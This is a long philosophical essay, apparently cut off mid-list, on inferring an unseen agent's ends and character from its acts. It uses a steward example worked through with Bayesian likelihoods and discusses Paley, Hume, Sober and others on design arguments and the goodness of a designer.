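# Inferring an unseen agent's character from its ends when its methods are unknown

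## The steps from what an agent does to what it is like

People often infer an unseen agent's character from its ends. They see the results of the agent's actions, work out from them what it was trying to achieve, and conclude what sort of agent it is. An agent here is anything that acts to bring something about, such as a person, a committee, a god, or perhaps a computer program. People often reason this way while knowing very little about how the agent works, and it is hard to say how much that ignorance matters.

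The question arose in eighteenth-century arguments about whether a world with so much suffering gives evidence of a good God. The English clergyman Joseph Butler put it most sharply in *Of the Government of God, Considered as a Scheme or Constitution*, a chapter of his *Analogy of Religion* (1736). He held that ignorance of an agent's means can be used to answer complaints about its conduct without undermining the proof of its purpose. The steps of the inference are the same for a humbler agent and easier to see there.

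### The steward and the tenants

Suppose the owner of a large estate lives abroad and leaves a steward to run everything. The tenants have never met the steward and receive orders through clerks. Over a few years, they see workmen dig drains across the wet fields and clerks strike old debts from the rent book. Then, in a hard winter, the estate's only mill closes without explanation, and families go hungry. What sort of person is the steward?

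To answer, the tenants have to take several steps, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

The first step is to infer an agent from an effect. Suppose some fields are drier than they were, and straight trenches lined with stone run through them. A run of dry summers could have dried the fields, but weather does not dig straight trenches and line them with stone, so somebody acted.

Next they infer an end from several effects. Drains and forgiven debts look like the work of someone who wants the tenants to prosper. Slightly less obviously, they also look like the work of someone who wants good rents from productive land and doesn't want indebted tenants to run away.

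The next step is from ends to character. Even if the steward really wanted the tenants to prosper this year, that may be because the owner was coming to inspect in the autumn. In that case the end was real but did not come from lasting kindness.

Finally, people predict further acts from the character they have inferred, which is usually why they took the earlier steps. A tenant who thinks the steward is kind will expect help when the harvest fails, and may sign a twenty-year lease because of that expectation.

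From here on, an *end* is a state of affairs an agent acts to bring about. A *means* is what the agent does or uses to reach an end. A *side effect* is a result of the means that the agent does not aim at, whether or not the agent foresees it. If the steward closes the mill to save on the millhands' wages, lower costs are the end, closing the mill is the means, and hunger in the cottages is a side effect. *Method* is broader than means. It covers how the agent gets from its ends to its acts, including what it can do, what means it has, and how it chooses among them. *Character* is the lasting disposition that explains which ends an agent pursues and what it will sacrifice for them.

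The line between means and side effect is the hardest of these to draw from outside. If the steward closes the mill to starve the tenants out, the act and the hunger are the same as before, but the hunger is now a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* draws the same contrast between a terror bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve and a tactical bomber who hits a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Philosophers have not agreed on how to classify cases where a harm is so close to the means that it seems part of what the agent intended. They call this the problem of closeness.

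People are also more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, according to research by Joshua Knobe that the same article reports. So a tenant who already resents the closure will tend to see the hunger as the steward's purpose. If he then cites that purpose as proof that the steward is cruel, his argument is circular.

What an agent does after causing a harm can help show whether it wanted that harm. An agent who regrets a harm will presumably try to reduce it. If the estate pays for carts in January to take the tenants' grain to the next mill, it becomes hard to believe that the steward wanted the tenants to go hungry.

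### Three kinds of ignorance

"We don't know how the steward works" can mean different things, and an argument that is sound under one meaning may fail under another.

Suppose a drain runs through a shelf of rock in the north field, and no one in the village can explain how it was cut. Their ignorance of the method hardly weakens the case that someone cut it, or that it is there to carry water.

The tenants may not know which means would serve an end. Perhaps damp has spoiled the grain in the mill's store, or the main shaft has cracked and will kill a millhand before spring. Closing the mill might then be the best thing anyone could do for them, though they see it as the opposite. Butler calls it partial ignorance when we know something of an agent's ends but not what would serve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates this with a novice watching a chess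 grandmaster. The novice knows that the grandmaster is trying to win but can't see how each move helps, and some moves may not seem to help at all. The comparison holds only in part, because the novice knew the grandmaster's end from the rules of chess before the game began, while the tenants must infer the steward's end from the same acts they are struggling to understand.

Or the tenants may not know how the steward chooses. He might be careful or hasty, follow the owner's written orders, or take advice from a foolish clerk. (Researchers who study artificial agents call this part of the method the planner, as distinct from the reward function, which states the agent's goals.) The tenants may remain ignorant of this even after they have resolved the other kind of ignorance. Suppose they open the mill and find the shaft cracked. They now know that closing it served their interests, but not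 whether the steward knew or cared, or shut it for some other reason and got lucky. A steward who reasons badly can do harm despite good intentions, or good despite bad ones.

### How much an act counts

To say how much any of this matters, we need to measure how strongly an act indicates an end, which we can do with probability theory.

A hypothesis has a *prior* probability, which is how probable it is before the new evidence comes in, and a *posterior* probability, which is how probable it is afterwards. Its *likelihood*, in a technical sense that differs from ordinary English, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Elliott Sober, in *The probabilistic turn*, distinguishes likelihood from probability with an example about noises in the attic. The hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there has a high likelihood, because you would very probably hear noise if they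 were, but it is still very improbable.

Bayes' rule, which goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes published in 1764, connects these quantities. It is simplest when it compares two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2, on evidence E:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The bar means "given". The last term is the prior odds, the ratio of the two priors. The middle term is the *likelihood ratio*. Their product is the posterior odds. The evidence enters only through the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is above 1, the evidence favours H1, and if it is below 1, H2. If it is exactly 1, the evidence makes no difference between them, however striking it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sums up the rule as unconditional probability times predictive power.

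Several pieces of evidence can together establish what none of them could alone, as a medical example from Sober illustrates. One person in a thousand has tuberculosis, and a test is positive for 96% of those who have it and 2% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.02 = 48. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so after one positive result the odds are 48 to 999, a probability of under 5%. After a second positive result, independent of the first, the combined ratio is 48 × 48 = 2,304, and the probability is just under 70%.

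A tenant might consider two hypotheses about the steward's end: the steward wants the tenants to prosper (*welfare*), or wants only money for the estate (*income*). The numbers here are made up for illustration. If the tenant starts out thinking that one steward in four cares about welfare, the prior odds are 1 to 3. Drains are equally likely on either hypothesis, since they raise both crops and rents, so the ratio is 1 and this large and expensive kindness doesn't change the odds. Forgiving the debts has a probability of 0.4 on welfare and 0.1 on income, a ratio of 4, which moves the odds to 4 to 3 in favour of welfare, or about 57%.

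That figure depends on there being only two hypotheses, but the steward might instead want to be popular, or plan to buy the estate cheaply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* acknowledges that a hypothesis nobody has yet thought of may account for the evidence better than any on the list, and that "none of the above" almost never has a calculable likelihood. One can also construct a hypothesis to fit every fact perfectly, for example that the steward means to ruin the tenants in year ten and until then does exactly what a kind steward would do. Because the evidence so far fits this hypothesis perfectly, only a low prior can count against it.

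### Where the method comes in

That leaves the mill. How probable is it that a steward who wants the tenants to prosper would close the mill in a hard winter? There's no answering that without some idea of what the steward knows and how the steward decides. If several methods are possible, the likelihood is an average over them, with each method weighted by how probable it is for an agent with that end:

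P(act | end) = sum over methods of P(act | end, method) × P(method | end)

This follows from the basic rules of probability. If the list of methods the steward could use to close the mill is complete and no two overlap, the probability of the closure is the sum of the probabilities of closure by each method.

Suppose the steward either acts on a surveyor's findings about the mill or sees only what the tenants see. A welfare-minded steward closes the mill with probability 0.8 after a survey, since it might have found something dangerous, and with probability 0.05 without one. An income-minded steward closes it with probability 0.2 in either case, because trade is slow in winter but wages must still be paid. Whether the closure points to a welfare-minded or an income-minded steward then depends on how likely a welfare-minded steward is to have had the survey done.

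| Probability of a survey, given welfare | Likelihood of closure on welfare | Likelihood ratio, welfare to income | Probability of welfare afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 2.125 | 74% |

The same closed mill counts against the steward in the first two rows, is neutral in the third, and counts in the steward's favour in the last. *Inductive Logic* makes the general point that hypotheses usually need auxiliary assumptions before they give any probability to the evidence, and that changing an assumption can reverse which hypothesis the evidence supports.

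A tenant who says he has no theory about surveys and judges by results alone still relies on a view about the steward's methods. If he reasons that no kind person would shut a mill in a winter like this, he is making quite a strong assumption, close to the one in the top row, that the steward knows only what the tenant knows.

He also may not pick whichever row suits him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article answers the worry about convenient assumptions by requiring separate evidence for them. If a clerk remembers a surveyor climbing about in the wheel-pit in October, the tenants have a reason to move down the table that doesn't depend on their already liking the steward. Without such evidence, they can still set bounds. If they can say only that the chance of a survey was between zero and a half, the likelihood ratio is between 0.25 and 2.125, and they can't tell whether the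 closure counts for or against the steward. If they can say that the chance was at most a tenth, the ratio is at most 0.625, so they know that the closure counts against him, but not exactly how much.

The average also affects how the evidence from several acts combines. Sober could multiply 48 by 48 because the two test results were independent, both given that the patient had the disease and given that she did not. Acts by one agent often aren't independent in this way, because the same method produces all of them. In Sober's example of dependence, half the coins in a world have two heads and half have two tails. The first toss of a randomly chosen coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, but its result determines the second.

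If the mill closes again the next winter, and the steward had a survey either for both winters or for neither, the ratios for the two closures cannot simply be multiplied, because the first closure changes the probability of a survey. In the second row of the table, where the chance of a survey starts at one in ten, the first closure has a ratio of 0.625, and multiplying would give 0.39 for the pair. But on the welfare hypothesis, the first closure raises the probability of a survey from 10% to 64%, because a kind steward without one would hardly ever have shut the mill. The second closure then has a probability of 0.53 on welfare against 0.2 on income, and the ratio for the pair is about 1.66. One closure therefore favours the income hypothesis, while two together moderately favour welfare. This result assumes that an income-minded steward decides afresh each year. If instead one such steward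 in five shuts the mill every winter as a settled policy to save wages, and the other four never shut it, the first closure is as probable on the income hypothesis as before, but the second is then certain. The ratio for the pair drops to about 0.33, and two closures are stronger evidence against the steward than one.

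## Recognising purpose without knowing how the thing was made

The tenants easily concluded that somebody had dug the drains, although none of them could explain how anyone had cut through the shelf of rock. It helped that they already knew there were people about and that people dig drains. Philosophers have argued mostly about a harder case, in which the supposed maker is not a person and nobody has ever watched it work.

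### Paley's watch

In *Natural Theology* (1802), William Paley imagines a walker on a heath who stubs a foot on a stone. Asked how the stone got there, the walker might answer that it had perhaps always been there. That answer would not be adequate for a watch. In a watch, a coiled spring turns a box, a chain carries the motion to a series of wheels, and the wheels move a pointer round the dial at a steady pace. If the parts had a different shape, size or order, the watch would not move or would not tell the time. Paley concludes that the watch had a maker who understood its construction and intended it to tell the time.

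Paley, an English clergyman, wanted to argue for the existence of God in the way we infer a maker from a watch, but nobody has seen God make anything. He answers that the inference from the watch would be just as strong if we had never seen one made, had never known anyone who could make one, and could not even understand how it was possible. We are in that position with the products of lost arts, and hardly one person in a million knows how a craftsman turns an oval frame on a lathe. He thinks this ignorance raises our opinion of the maker's skill and gives us no reason to doubt that there was a maker. He also claims that it makes no difference whether the agent is human, belongs to another species, or has in some respects a different nature.

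He treats ignorance of how the watch works in the same way. A watch that keeps bad time is still evidently for telling the time. If the walker can't discover what some wheel does, or even finds that the watch runs as well without it, the fit among the other parts is still equally good evidence. Someone who knows the use of the watch, and can see that its parts serve that use, "knows enough for his argument".

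Paley then compares the eye with a telescope. Both bend light to form an image, following the same laws of optics. Light entering the eye from water needs a more convex surface to bend it than light entering from air, and a fish's lens is in fact much rounder than a land animal's. Nobody could explain how the image at the back of the eye gives rise to seeing, and Paley conceded that perhaps nobody ever would. But the eye has to form an image before an animal can see distinctly, and we can examine how well it does that.

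### Hume on the making of worlds

David Hume had attacked this kind of argument more than twenty years earlier, in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). His sceptic, Philo, argues against Cleanthes, who believes in design. Philo says that when we see a house, we are certain it had a builder because we have seen builders make houses. We become less certain as the cases grow less alike. Having seen blood circulate in some people, we are sure that it circulates in others. If we had seen it circulate only in frogs and fishes, we would have only a strong presumption that it does so in people. The inference that sap circulates in plants because blood circulates in animals is weaker still, and Philo reports that careful experiments proved it wrong. The universe, he argues, is hardly like a house. There is only one, and nobody watched it begin. To infer that it came from something like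 human thought, we would need "experience of the origin of worlds".

Philo also denies that order is by itself evidence of design. Before we had any experience, we could not have said whether mind or matter was the more likely source of order. We connect watches with minds only because experience has taught us that pieces of steel thrown together never make a watch, while ideas in a mind somehow arrange themselves into the plan of one.

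If Philo is right, Paley's walker knows more than Paley admits, because although he may never have seen anyone make a watch, he has seen people make other useful things all his life. The lost arts don't help Paley, since we know that the artists were human. To test the claim about agents of a different nature, we would also have to remove what the walker knows about human makers, and Philo would expect that to leave no basis for the inference.

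Cleanthes objects that by this standard nobody could show that the earth moves, since nobody has seen other earths moving. Philo replies that we have, since the moon and Venus are other earths. He adds that Galileo had to establish the likeness feature by feature before anyone could argue from one body to another.

Cleanthes has a better reply in the next part of Hume's book. He imagines everyone on earth hearing a voice from the clouds at the same moment, far louder than any human voice, speaking to each nation in its own language and giving good advice. Nobody would attribute the voice to the wind, even though they had no experience of anything like it. He also imagines a library of books that grow and reproduce like plants, and asks whether anyone could read one and doubt that its earliest ancestor came from a mind.

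The example of the voice makes Philo's rule hard to accept as it stands. The voice differs from a human one in loudness and reach, but that matters little, because it utters sensible sentences, and in our experience those come from minds. So the likeness that counts is in the features that go with agency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* interprets Paley as relying on this kind of likeness. On this reading, his sign of design is that a thing does something an intelligent agent would value, and could not do it if its parts had a different size, shape or arrangement. Eyes and watches can share that sign however much they differ otherwise. This answers Hume's point about overall likeness, but we still need a reason to trust the sign. People have been able to check it only where they already knew whether there was a maker, and the makers they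 knew of were human.

### Sober's demand for goals and abilities

Elliott Sober, whose gremlins in the attic illustrated the difference between likelihood and probability, recast the dispute in *The Design Argument* (2004). In his version, the evidence is some feature of living things, such as the vertebrate eye in all its detail. One hypothesis is that an intelligent designer made it, and the other is that it came about by chance. The eye favours design only if

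P(eye | design) > P(eye | chance)

Even if an outcome is very improbable by chance, we can't infer design until we also know how probable the outcome would be if someone had designed it. Defenders of design tend to leave out this second probability. In a fair deal, any particular hand of thirteen cards comes up about once in 635 billion times, whether it is a dull mixture or thirteen spades. We suspect the dealer only when the hand is all spades, because we know what card sharps want and what they can do with a pack, and a cheat would have had no reason to arrange the dull hand.

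We can't say how probable the eye would be if there was an intelligent designer until we assume something about what the designer would want and could do. If we are unsure, we can average over the possible goals and abilities, as the tenants averaged over the chance of a survey.

The likelihood of the eye is 1 if its designer wanted exactly this eye and could certainly make it, and 0 if the designer would never want it or could not make it. Sober asks what justifies giving one such designer more weight than another. Inferring that the designer wanted eyes from the fact that eyes exist assumes that there was a designer. A believer in chance could likewise assume a chance process that was bound to produce eyes, and would also get a likelihood of 1. Sober therefore requires independent evidence of the designer's goals and abilities, meaning evidence that we could accept without already believing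 that someone designed the eye.

We have that evidence for watches, because we know that people like to know the time and can work brass and steel. A being who can do anything is harder to predict than a more limited engineer, as Sober points out. Paley's comparison with the telescope depends on such a limit. He declines to discuss where the laws of optics came from and takes them as fixed, and a fish needs a rounder lens only if they are. An engineer who must work within those laws will use lenses, but a being who made the laws could perhaps have let fish see without lenses.

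The nineteenth-century logician John Venn had already set a similar limit. He held that we can infer design from an arrangement only if the agent is enough like us that we can judge how it would act.

Some inferences about unfamiliar agents do meet the standard. Sober points out that people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) look for radio energy packed into a narrow band of frequencies, not for clever messages such as lists of prime numbers. Human transmitters produce narrowband signals, and no known natural source does. The searchers needn't know what the aliens are saying, or whether they want anyone to hear it. But they do have to assume that creatures elsewhere might build transmitters for reasons roughly like ours. Their reasoning is closer to Galileo's than to Paley's, because it extends a known case to one that is similar in the relevant respect.

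Sober holds critics of design to the same rule. Giant pandas strip bamboo with a "thumb" that is really an enlarged wrist bone. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Panda's Thumb* (1980) that such makeshift arrangements are evidence for evolution, because a sensible designer would not have built them. Gould therefore gives P(thumb | design) a very low value. But to do that, he has to know what a designer would have wanted for pandas and how much an elegant thumb would have mattered. Sober thinks Gould had no independent evidence for his assumptions about this, just as Paley had none for assuming that a designer would want a good eye.

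### Are the agents we know enough?

Archaeology seems to pose a problem for Sober, because museums own many objects whose use nobody knows, yet archaeologists are sure that someone made them. Sober raises the problem himself with a story about the biologist John Maynard Smith, who inspected a warehouse of German equipment during the Second World War. Maynard Smith and his colleagues often had no idea what a machine was for, but they had no doubt that people had designed it. Sober concedes that we don't need to know the maker's particular goal. We can average over many possible goals if we have some reason to think that the likelier ones would lead to such an object, and we have plenty of reason to think so when the makers are human.

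Lydia McGrew argues in *Testability, Likelihoods, and Design* (2004) that this concession undermines most of Sober's case. If archaeologists can manage without knowing what this maker wanted, they must get the likelihood from something more general. She proposes that it comes from how often the agents we know produce things with this sort of complicated and useful structure. We can estimate that frequency, at least roughly, without evidence about the particular designer's motives.

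The estimate of how likely an agent was to produce something can be very rough if chance is the only rival explanation. In an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a computer picks 28 characters at random from the letters of the alphabet and the space. Its chance of producing the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL is about 1 in 10^40. Suppose a traveller finds this line on a rock and cautiously guesses that an agent had only one chance in a trillion (10^12) of cutting those particular words. The likelihood ratio still favours an agent over random marks by 10^28 to 1. If her guess was a million times too high, the ratio is 10^22 to 1.

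Sober can answer that for a being wholly unlike us, we can't justify even a probability of one in a trillion. McGrew's frequencies come from creatures with bodies, needs and a few decades to live, and applying them to a maker of universes looks like the step from blood to sap. Their underlying disagreement is over whether agents share tendencies simply because they are agents, so that experience of some tells us about the rest. To a small extent they must, because any agent acts to bring something about, so useful arrangements ought to be more common where there are capable agents than where there is only chance. But we can learn only from particular agents how much more common those arrangements are and which uses they serve.

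Boudry and Leuridan (2011), in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong*, object to Sober's rule itself, arguing that its restriction on auxiliary assumptions forbids kinds of everyday reasoning that are clearly valid. A break-in might be an example. Suppose a woman comes home to find her back door broken open and nothing missing except a box of old letters. She had no earlier evidence that anybody wanted the letters, but from the door and the missing box together she concludes that somebody broke in and was after the letters.

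Sober could say that she had independent evidence, since she knew that burglars exist and that people sometimes want letters. But this is evidence about people in general. Sober's rule is too strict unless such evidence is enough, in which case the rule is harmless to everyday reasoning and McGrew is asking for the right kind of evidence.

Boudry and Leuridan think the design argument fails because it conflicts with the empirical evidence and lacks unification, the virtue of accounting for many facts with few assumptions. But they also think Sober is wrong to dismiss arguments from imperfection and from evil. The panda's thumb suggests why they may be right. Paley inferred from the eye that its maker knew the most secret laws of optics. If that inference is fair, we should expect competent work elsewhere, so the panda's makeshift thumb counts against the designer Paley described. Paley could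 reply that the designer had a special reason to give the panda such a thumb, but he would then need another reason for the next awkward organ, and each addition makes the whole account less probable.

Lutz (2011), in *On Likelihoodism and Intelligent Design*, also criticises Sober's claim that design is untestable. He argues that the claim relies on a contentious hidden premise, and that within Sober's own framework a theory could be testable against a rival even if it made no predictions itself.

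### Natural selection as a rival

The alternative to design considered so far has been chance. Philo could only say that, for all we know, matter might contain some source of order. Charles Darwin found one in natural selection. Living things copy themselves with occasional errors. An error that helps an organism survive and breed becomes more common, later errors build on it, and over millions of years complicated and useful organs can develop.

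Dawkins used his sentence to show how much difference it makes to build on earlier tries, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One program starts over with every try, and he estimated that it would need about 10^30 years to produce the sentence. Another copies a random string with a few errors, keeps whichever copy is closest to the target, and breeds from that. It produced the sentence after 43 generations, in about half an hour. The example is misleading in one way, because Dawkins was an agent with an end and chose the target, while natural selection has no target. At each stage the variants that leave the most offspring become common, whether or not they are on the way to anything.

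Natural selection can produce an eye that nobody made for any end. The eye still has a function, which is the useful work that made it spread, and functions look much like ends. In Hume's dialogue, Cleanthes says that stairs were plainly contrived for legs to climb, and that legs were contrived for climbing too. A carpenter planned the stairs, but natural selection could have produced the legs without anyone planning them. Paley's walker therefore cannot infer a purpose just from knowing a thing's use and seeing that its parts serve it. He also has to rule out processes that produce such a fit without anyone intending it.

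Rough frequencies work well against chance but are of little use for comparing design with selection. Suppose a designer would make this eye one time in a trillion. That is still far more probable than the eye arising by chance, but if selection would produce it one time in a million, the likelihood ratio favours selection by a million to one. These figures are again invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Dawkins, claims that evolution makes complex organisms more probable than design does. Sober could accept neither this claim nor Paley's without evidence of what a designer would do. But the defender of design is the one offering the eye as proof, and he can't show that it favours his side without a likelihood for design.

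Paley came close to considering the problem in his second chapter, where the walker discovers that the watch contains tools for making another watch like itself. Paley thinks this should only increase our admiration for the original maker, because the parent watch no more designed its offspring than the stream that drives a mill designed the mill. He is right about watches that always copy themselves perfectly. But if the copies vary and some outbreed others, selection might explain the later watches. Ordinary watches and stone tools don't breed, so selection offers no direct rival explanation of them. This is why Darwin's theory could badly damage the design argument about eyes without undermining what archaeologists infer from tools.

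Some theists accepted evolution but argued that the process itself was designed. The theologian F. R. Tennant thought that evolution, with its many interlocking adaptations, needed a purposive intelligence behind it. Natural selection can't explain the conditions it depends on, so it isn't a rival to design as an explanation of them. But nobody has watched agents set up such conditions for a universe, so Hume's objection applies to Tennant's argument too.

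### How much knowledge of method is needed

Paley was right about cases like the drain through the rock. The workmen may have used chisels or gunpowder, or heated the rock and thrown cold water on it, but if somebody wanted the field drained, any of these methods would have produced much the same drain. The average over methods is therefore about the same however the tenants weight them. This was not true of the mill, because a kind steward with a survey would act differently from one without. Not knowing the method does little harm if the methods we think likely all lead to the same result, which is why nobody needs to understand lathes to know that someone made an oval frame.

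We need reason to think that an agent, if there was one, would have had some workable method and some use for the result. We have this for human makers from long acquaintance, and for aliens with radios by extrapolating cautiously from ourselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows design inferences only where we already have strong reason to believe that agents able to produce the thing exist. That seems too strict, since strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. A narrow-band signal could persuade an astronomer who had thought aliens improbable, provided she had some idea of what aliens with transmitters would do.

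She would also have to know what natural sources of radio can do. Paley's argument about the eye allowed for ignorance of the maker's methods, but it failed because he didn't know nature's. So recognising purpose requires a general knowledge of agents and a fairly good knowledge of the alternatives, but very little knowledge of the particular agent.

Even if we correctly infer that something was made for a purpose, most of the agent's character remains open. Philo asks why several gods might not have combined to make a world, since many people combine to build a ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* treats the claim that the designer is God as a separate step. Paley also wanted to show that the designer is good, but a fit between parts and use can't show that by itself, because a torture device such as a thumbscrew has that fit too, just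 as a watch does.

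## From purposes to goodness

A thumbscrew is as well suited to its purpose as a watch is, so Paley needed a separate argument to show that the designer of nature is good. The same problem arises with ordinary agents. A farmer may give his geese shelter, clean water and as much grain as they can eat, but only to fatten them for slaughter at Christmas. An agent can therefore act for a purpose, and benefit others by what it makes, without being benevolent. A benevolent agent wants the benefit for its own sake, and wants it enough to keep pursuing it when something else is at stake.

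### Paley's two arguments

In chapter 26 of *Natural Theology*, Paley argues for God's goodness on two grounds. The first is that in the great majority of cases where we can see contrivance in nature, the contrivance is beneficial. The second is that God added pleasure to animal sensations beyond what was necessary for any other purpose, or used pleasure where pain would have served the same purpose.

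Paley draws his evidence about useful parts from the bodies of animals, since only beings that can feel are proper objects of benevolence. Nearly every part of an animal has a known use to the animal itself. He also thinks that animals are mostly happy, and his examples are newborn flies that dart about for no purpose, aphids that never stop sucking sap, and young shrimps leaping from the water in such numbers that they looked like a thick mist along the edge of the sea. He argues that people notice illness and misfortune because these are exceptions. A dispensary near him had admitted 6,420 patients in six years and reported 5,476 cures and 234 deaths.

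Paley then tries to eliminate the alternatives. When God created human beings, he wished them to be happy, wished them to be miserable, or did not care. If he had wanted them to be miserable, he could have made everything taste bitter and every touch sting. If he did not care, it was luck both that our senses can give us pleasure and that the world is full of things that please them. Paley thinks this is too much to attribute to luck, so he concludes that God wished us to be happy.

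Some of this evidence is weak. A shrimp, for example, may leap to escape a fish. But Paley himself saw the more serious problem, the one about the geese. An animal needs a working stomach and limbs to live, so a malevolent creator would have had to provide them too. Paley concedes that such things may prove the maker's power and intelligence but "do not prove his goodness". A working stomach is about as probable if the creator is malevolent as if he is benevolent, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and adding more examples of this kind doesn't help.

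The argument therefore depends mostly on surplus pleasure. Animals must eat, but the pain of hunger would be enough to make them do it, so food didn't also need to taste good. Peach juice gives pleasure on the palate but not on the palm of the hand. We could also have heard without enjoying harmony and smelled without enjoying fragrance. Paley, who credits the idea to a Dr Balguy, can explain these pleasures only by the creator's benevolence.

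This is better evidence, because it depends on finding a benefit that the agent's other ends would not explain. But it is hard to be sure that the pleasure is surplus. Hunger makes an animal eat but does not direct it to particular foods, and taste may do that. Paley himself describes insects that the pleasure of taste leads to a few kinds of plants, though they will eat others if hunger drives them to it. If natural selection shaped taste, animals that enjoyed the food that suited them would have left more offspring, and benevolence would not be needed to explain their pleasure.

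Paley's argument can also be reversed. If unnecessary pleasures are evidence of kindness, unnecessary pains ought to be evidence against it. Paley asks why anyone would add pleasure to hunger, and Philo, the sceptic in Hume's *Dialogues*, asks why anyone would add pain to pleasure. Philo thinks that pleasure alone could have moved animals to act. A thirsty animal might feel its pleasure lessen and go looking for water, without ever being in pain. He also lists gout, rheumatism and toothache alongside music and laughter as things we could survive without. Morriston (2014), in *Skeptical Demonism*, opens his own version of Hume's argument with that passage.

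### Whether teeth are made to ache

Paley accepts that there is evil in the world but says it is never the purpose of a contrivance. He writes that "teeth are contrived to eat, not to ache." The aching is incidental, perhaps inseparable from having teeth, and he doesn't mind if someone calls it a defect. Similarly, a sickle often cuts the reaper's hand, but nobody would say it is made for that. To describe an instrument of torture, however, you would have to say that one part stretches the sinews and another breaks the bones. Paley says no anatomist has ever found an organ made to cause pain. If an anatomist comes across a part whose use he doesn't know, the worst he says is that it is useless.

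This is the distinction between an end and a side effect, and Paley is clearly right about the sickle. We can tell he is right because we know that reapers want corn, not wounds, and that a blade that cuts stalks will also cut fingers. If a smith discovered how to make, for the same price, a blade that cuts straw but not skin, and went on selling the old kind, we would start to wonder about his intentions. When we call a harm a side effect, we are assuming something about the agent's means: that the agent could not have reached the end without the harm, could have avoided it only by giving something up, or didn't know how to avoid it.

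Calling toothache a side effect therefore assumes that God could not have made teeth that chew without aching, or had some reason not to. Philo thinks the capacity for pain had to be specially contrived, just as sight and hearing did. Paley partly agrees, since he regards pain as a useful warning. He had talked to patients who lost toes and fingers to frostbite because they felt nothing until it was too late. But if pain is a means of protecting the body, we can ask whether it had to be so severe, or to last for weeks in someone who can do nothing about it. We could answer that for a human engineer by finding out what alarms he knew how to build and what they cost, but we can't find that out about the maker of the laws of nature.

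The excuse also weakens as the agent becomes more powerful. A blacksmith can't make a tool sharp without making it dangerous, but a being who can do anything could separate almost any benefit from its harm. Paley's other suggestion, that the aching is a defect, preserves the maker's kindness but implies that he lacks skill.

He cannot use either suggestion for venom. He admits that the viper's fang, like the claws and beaks of predators, is as plainly made for wounding as any organ is for its purpose. So he asks whether the harm is evil in the end. The fang defends the viper and may give its prey a quicker death. Predators also keep numbers down, and the animals they eat make up for the losses by breeding fast, as the butterfly does by laying six hundred eggs when an elephant has only one calf.

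This defence would also work for the rack, since its builder may have wanted confessions and stretched sinews only as a means. Paley judges the rack by its direct effect but the fang by its further purpose. If we judge both by direct effect, the fang counts against its maker. If we judge both by further purpose, the rack is no longer a clear case of malice, and we would need to know the further purposes of both.

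He adds that since the rest of nature is so benevolent, we should presume that venom and predation have good consequences we can't see, though he says this would not be reasonable if venom and predation were the only evidence we had. That is fair, and tenants who have had ten good years from a steward may give him the benefit of the doubt in the eleventh. But their reason for doing so is the ten good years. Those years can outweigh the bad one, but they don't make it count in his favour unless the tenants can also learn something from them about how he makes decisions.

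### Hume's rule of proportion

More than fifty years before *Natural Theology*, Hume set a limit on arguments of this sort. In section XI of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), a friend of the narrator imagines how the Greek philosopher Epicurus might have defended to the Athenians his denial that the gods govern human affairs. The friend grants that the order of nature proves that there are gods, and asks what else it proves about them.

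Hume's rule is that we may credit a cause only with the qualities it needs to produce the effect. If one pan of a balance rises with ten ounces in it, the weight in the other pan must be more than ten ounces, but we have no reason to say that it is more than a hundred. Someone who had seen only a painting by Zeuxis could not know that he was also a sculptor. So if the gods made the world, they have as much power, intelligence and benevolence as we find in it, and we can't claim any more for them. We can't argue from a flawed world to a perfect maker and then from that maker to a better world later on.

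If this is right, we cannot predict the agent's further acts. Even ascribing a character to the agent goes beyond the acts we have seen, because a character is a lasting disposition.

The narrator objects that we infer more than we observe all the time. When we see a half-finished building with bricks and mortar lying around it, we expect somebody to finish it. When we see one footprint on a beach, we infer that there was another foot. The friend replies that we can do this because we know about people from other experience. Taken alone, the print shows only that something of that shape pressed into the sand. But we know God only through this one world, and God belongs to no kind of thing we have met before.

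The tenants are in the same position as the man on the beach. They have known other stewards and employers, so when this steward forgives their debts, they may reasonably expect some help in a bad year. Hume's rule applies fully only when the agent is unlike anything we have met.

The friend's use of the rule has two problems. The rising pan shows that the other weight is more than ten ounces, but not that it is only slightly more. If the shopkeeper owns only pound weights, it is a pound. The rule is more plausible as a ban on inferring more than the effect requires without background knowledge than as permission to infer exactly that much. The friend also concedes too much to his opponents. He says we may infer as much goodness in the maker as the universe shows. But a cause doesn't need any goodness to produce benefits, as the farmer with the geese shows. By his own rule, he should have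 allowed benevolence only where nothing else would explain the benefit.

### Philo's four hypotheses

In Part XI of the *Dialogues*, Hume applies a stricter standard. Cleanthes, who believes in design, suggests that God may be good and wise but finite. Such a being might have to accept a smaller evil to avoid a larger one, and might produce a world just like ours.

Philo answers by imagining someone of limited intelligence who has never seen the world and is told that a very good, wise and powerful being made it. This person would expect a much better world than ours and would be surprised when he arrived. But if he had solid grounds for his belief about the maker, he would keep it and attribute his surprise to his own ignorance. Philo points out that nobody has given us those grounds in advance. We have to work out whether the maker is good from the world itself, and we can't base that conclusion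 on reasons we don't know about.

He compares the world to a badly planned house, noisy, dark and tiring to live in, with rooms that are too hot or too cold. We would blame the architect for the plan as a whole, even if he could show that moving any one door would make things worse, and even if we couldn't draw a better plan ourselves.

Philo traces most suffering to four features of the plan:

- Pain, as well as pleasure, moves animals to act.
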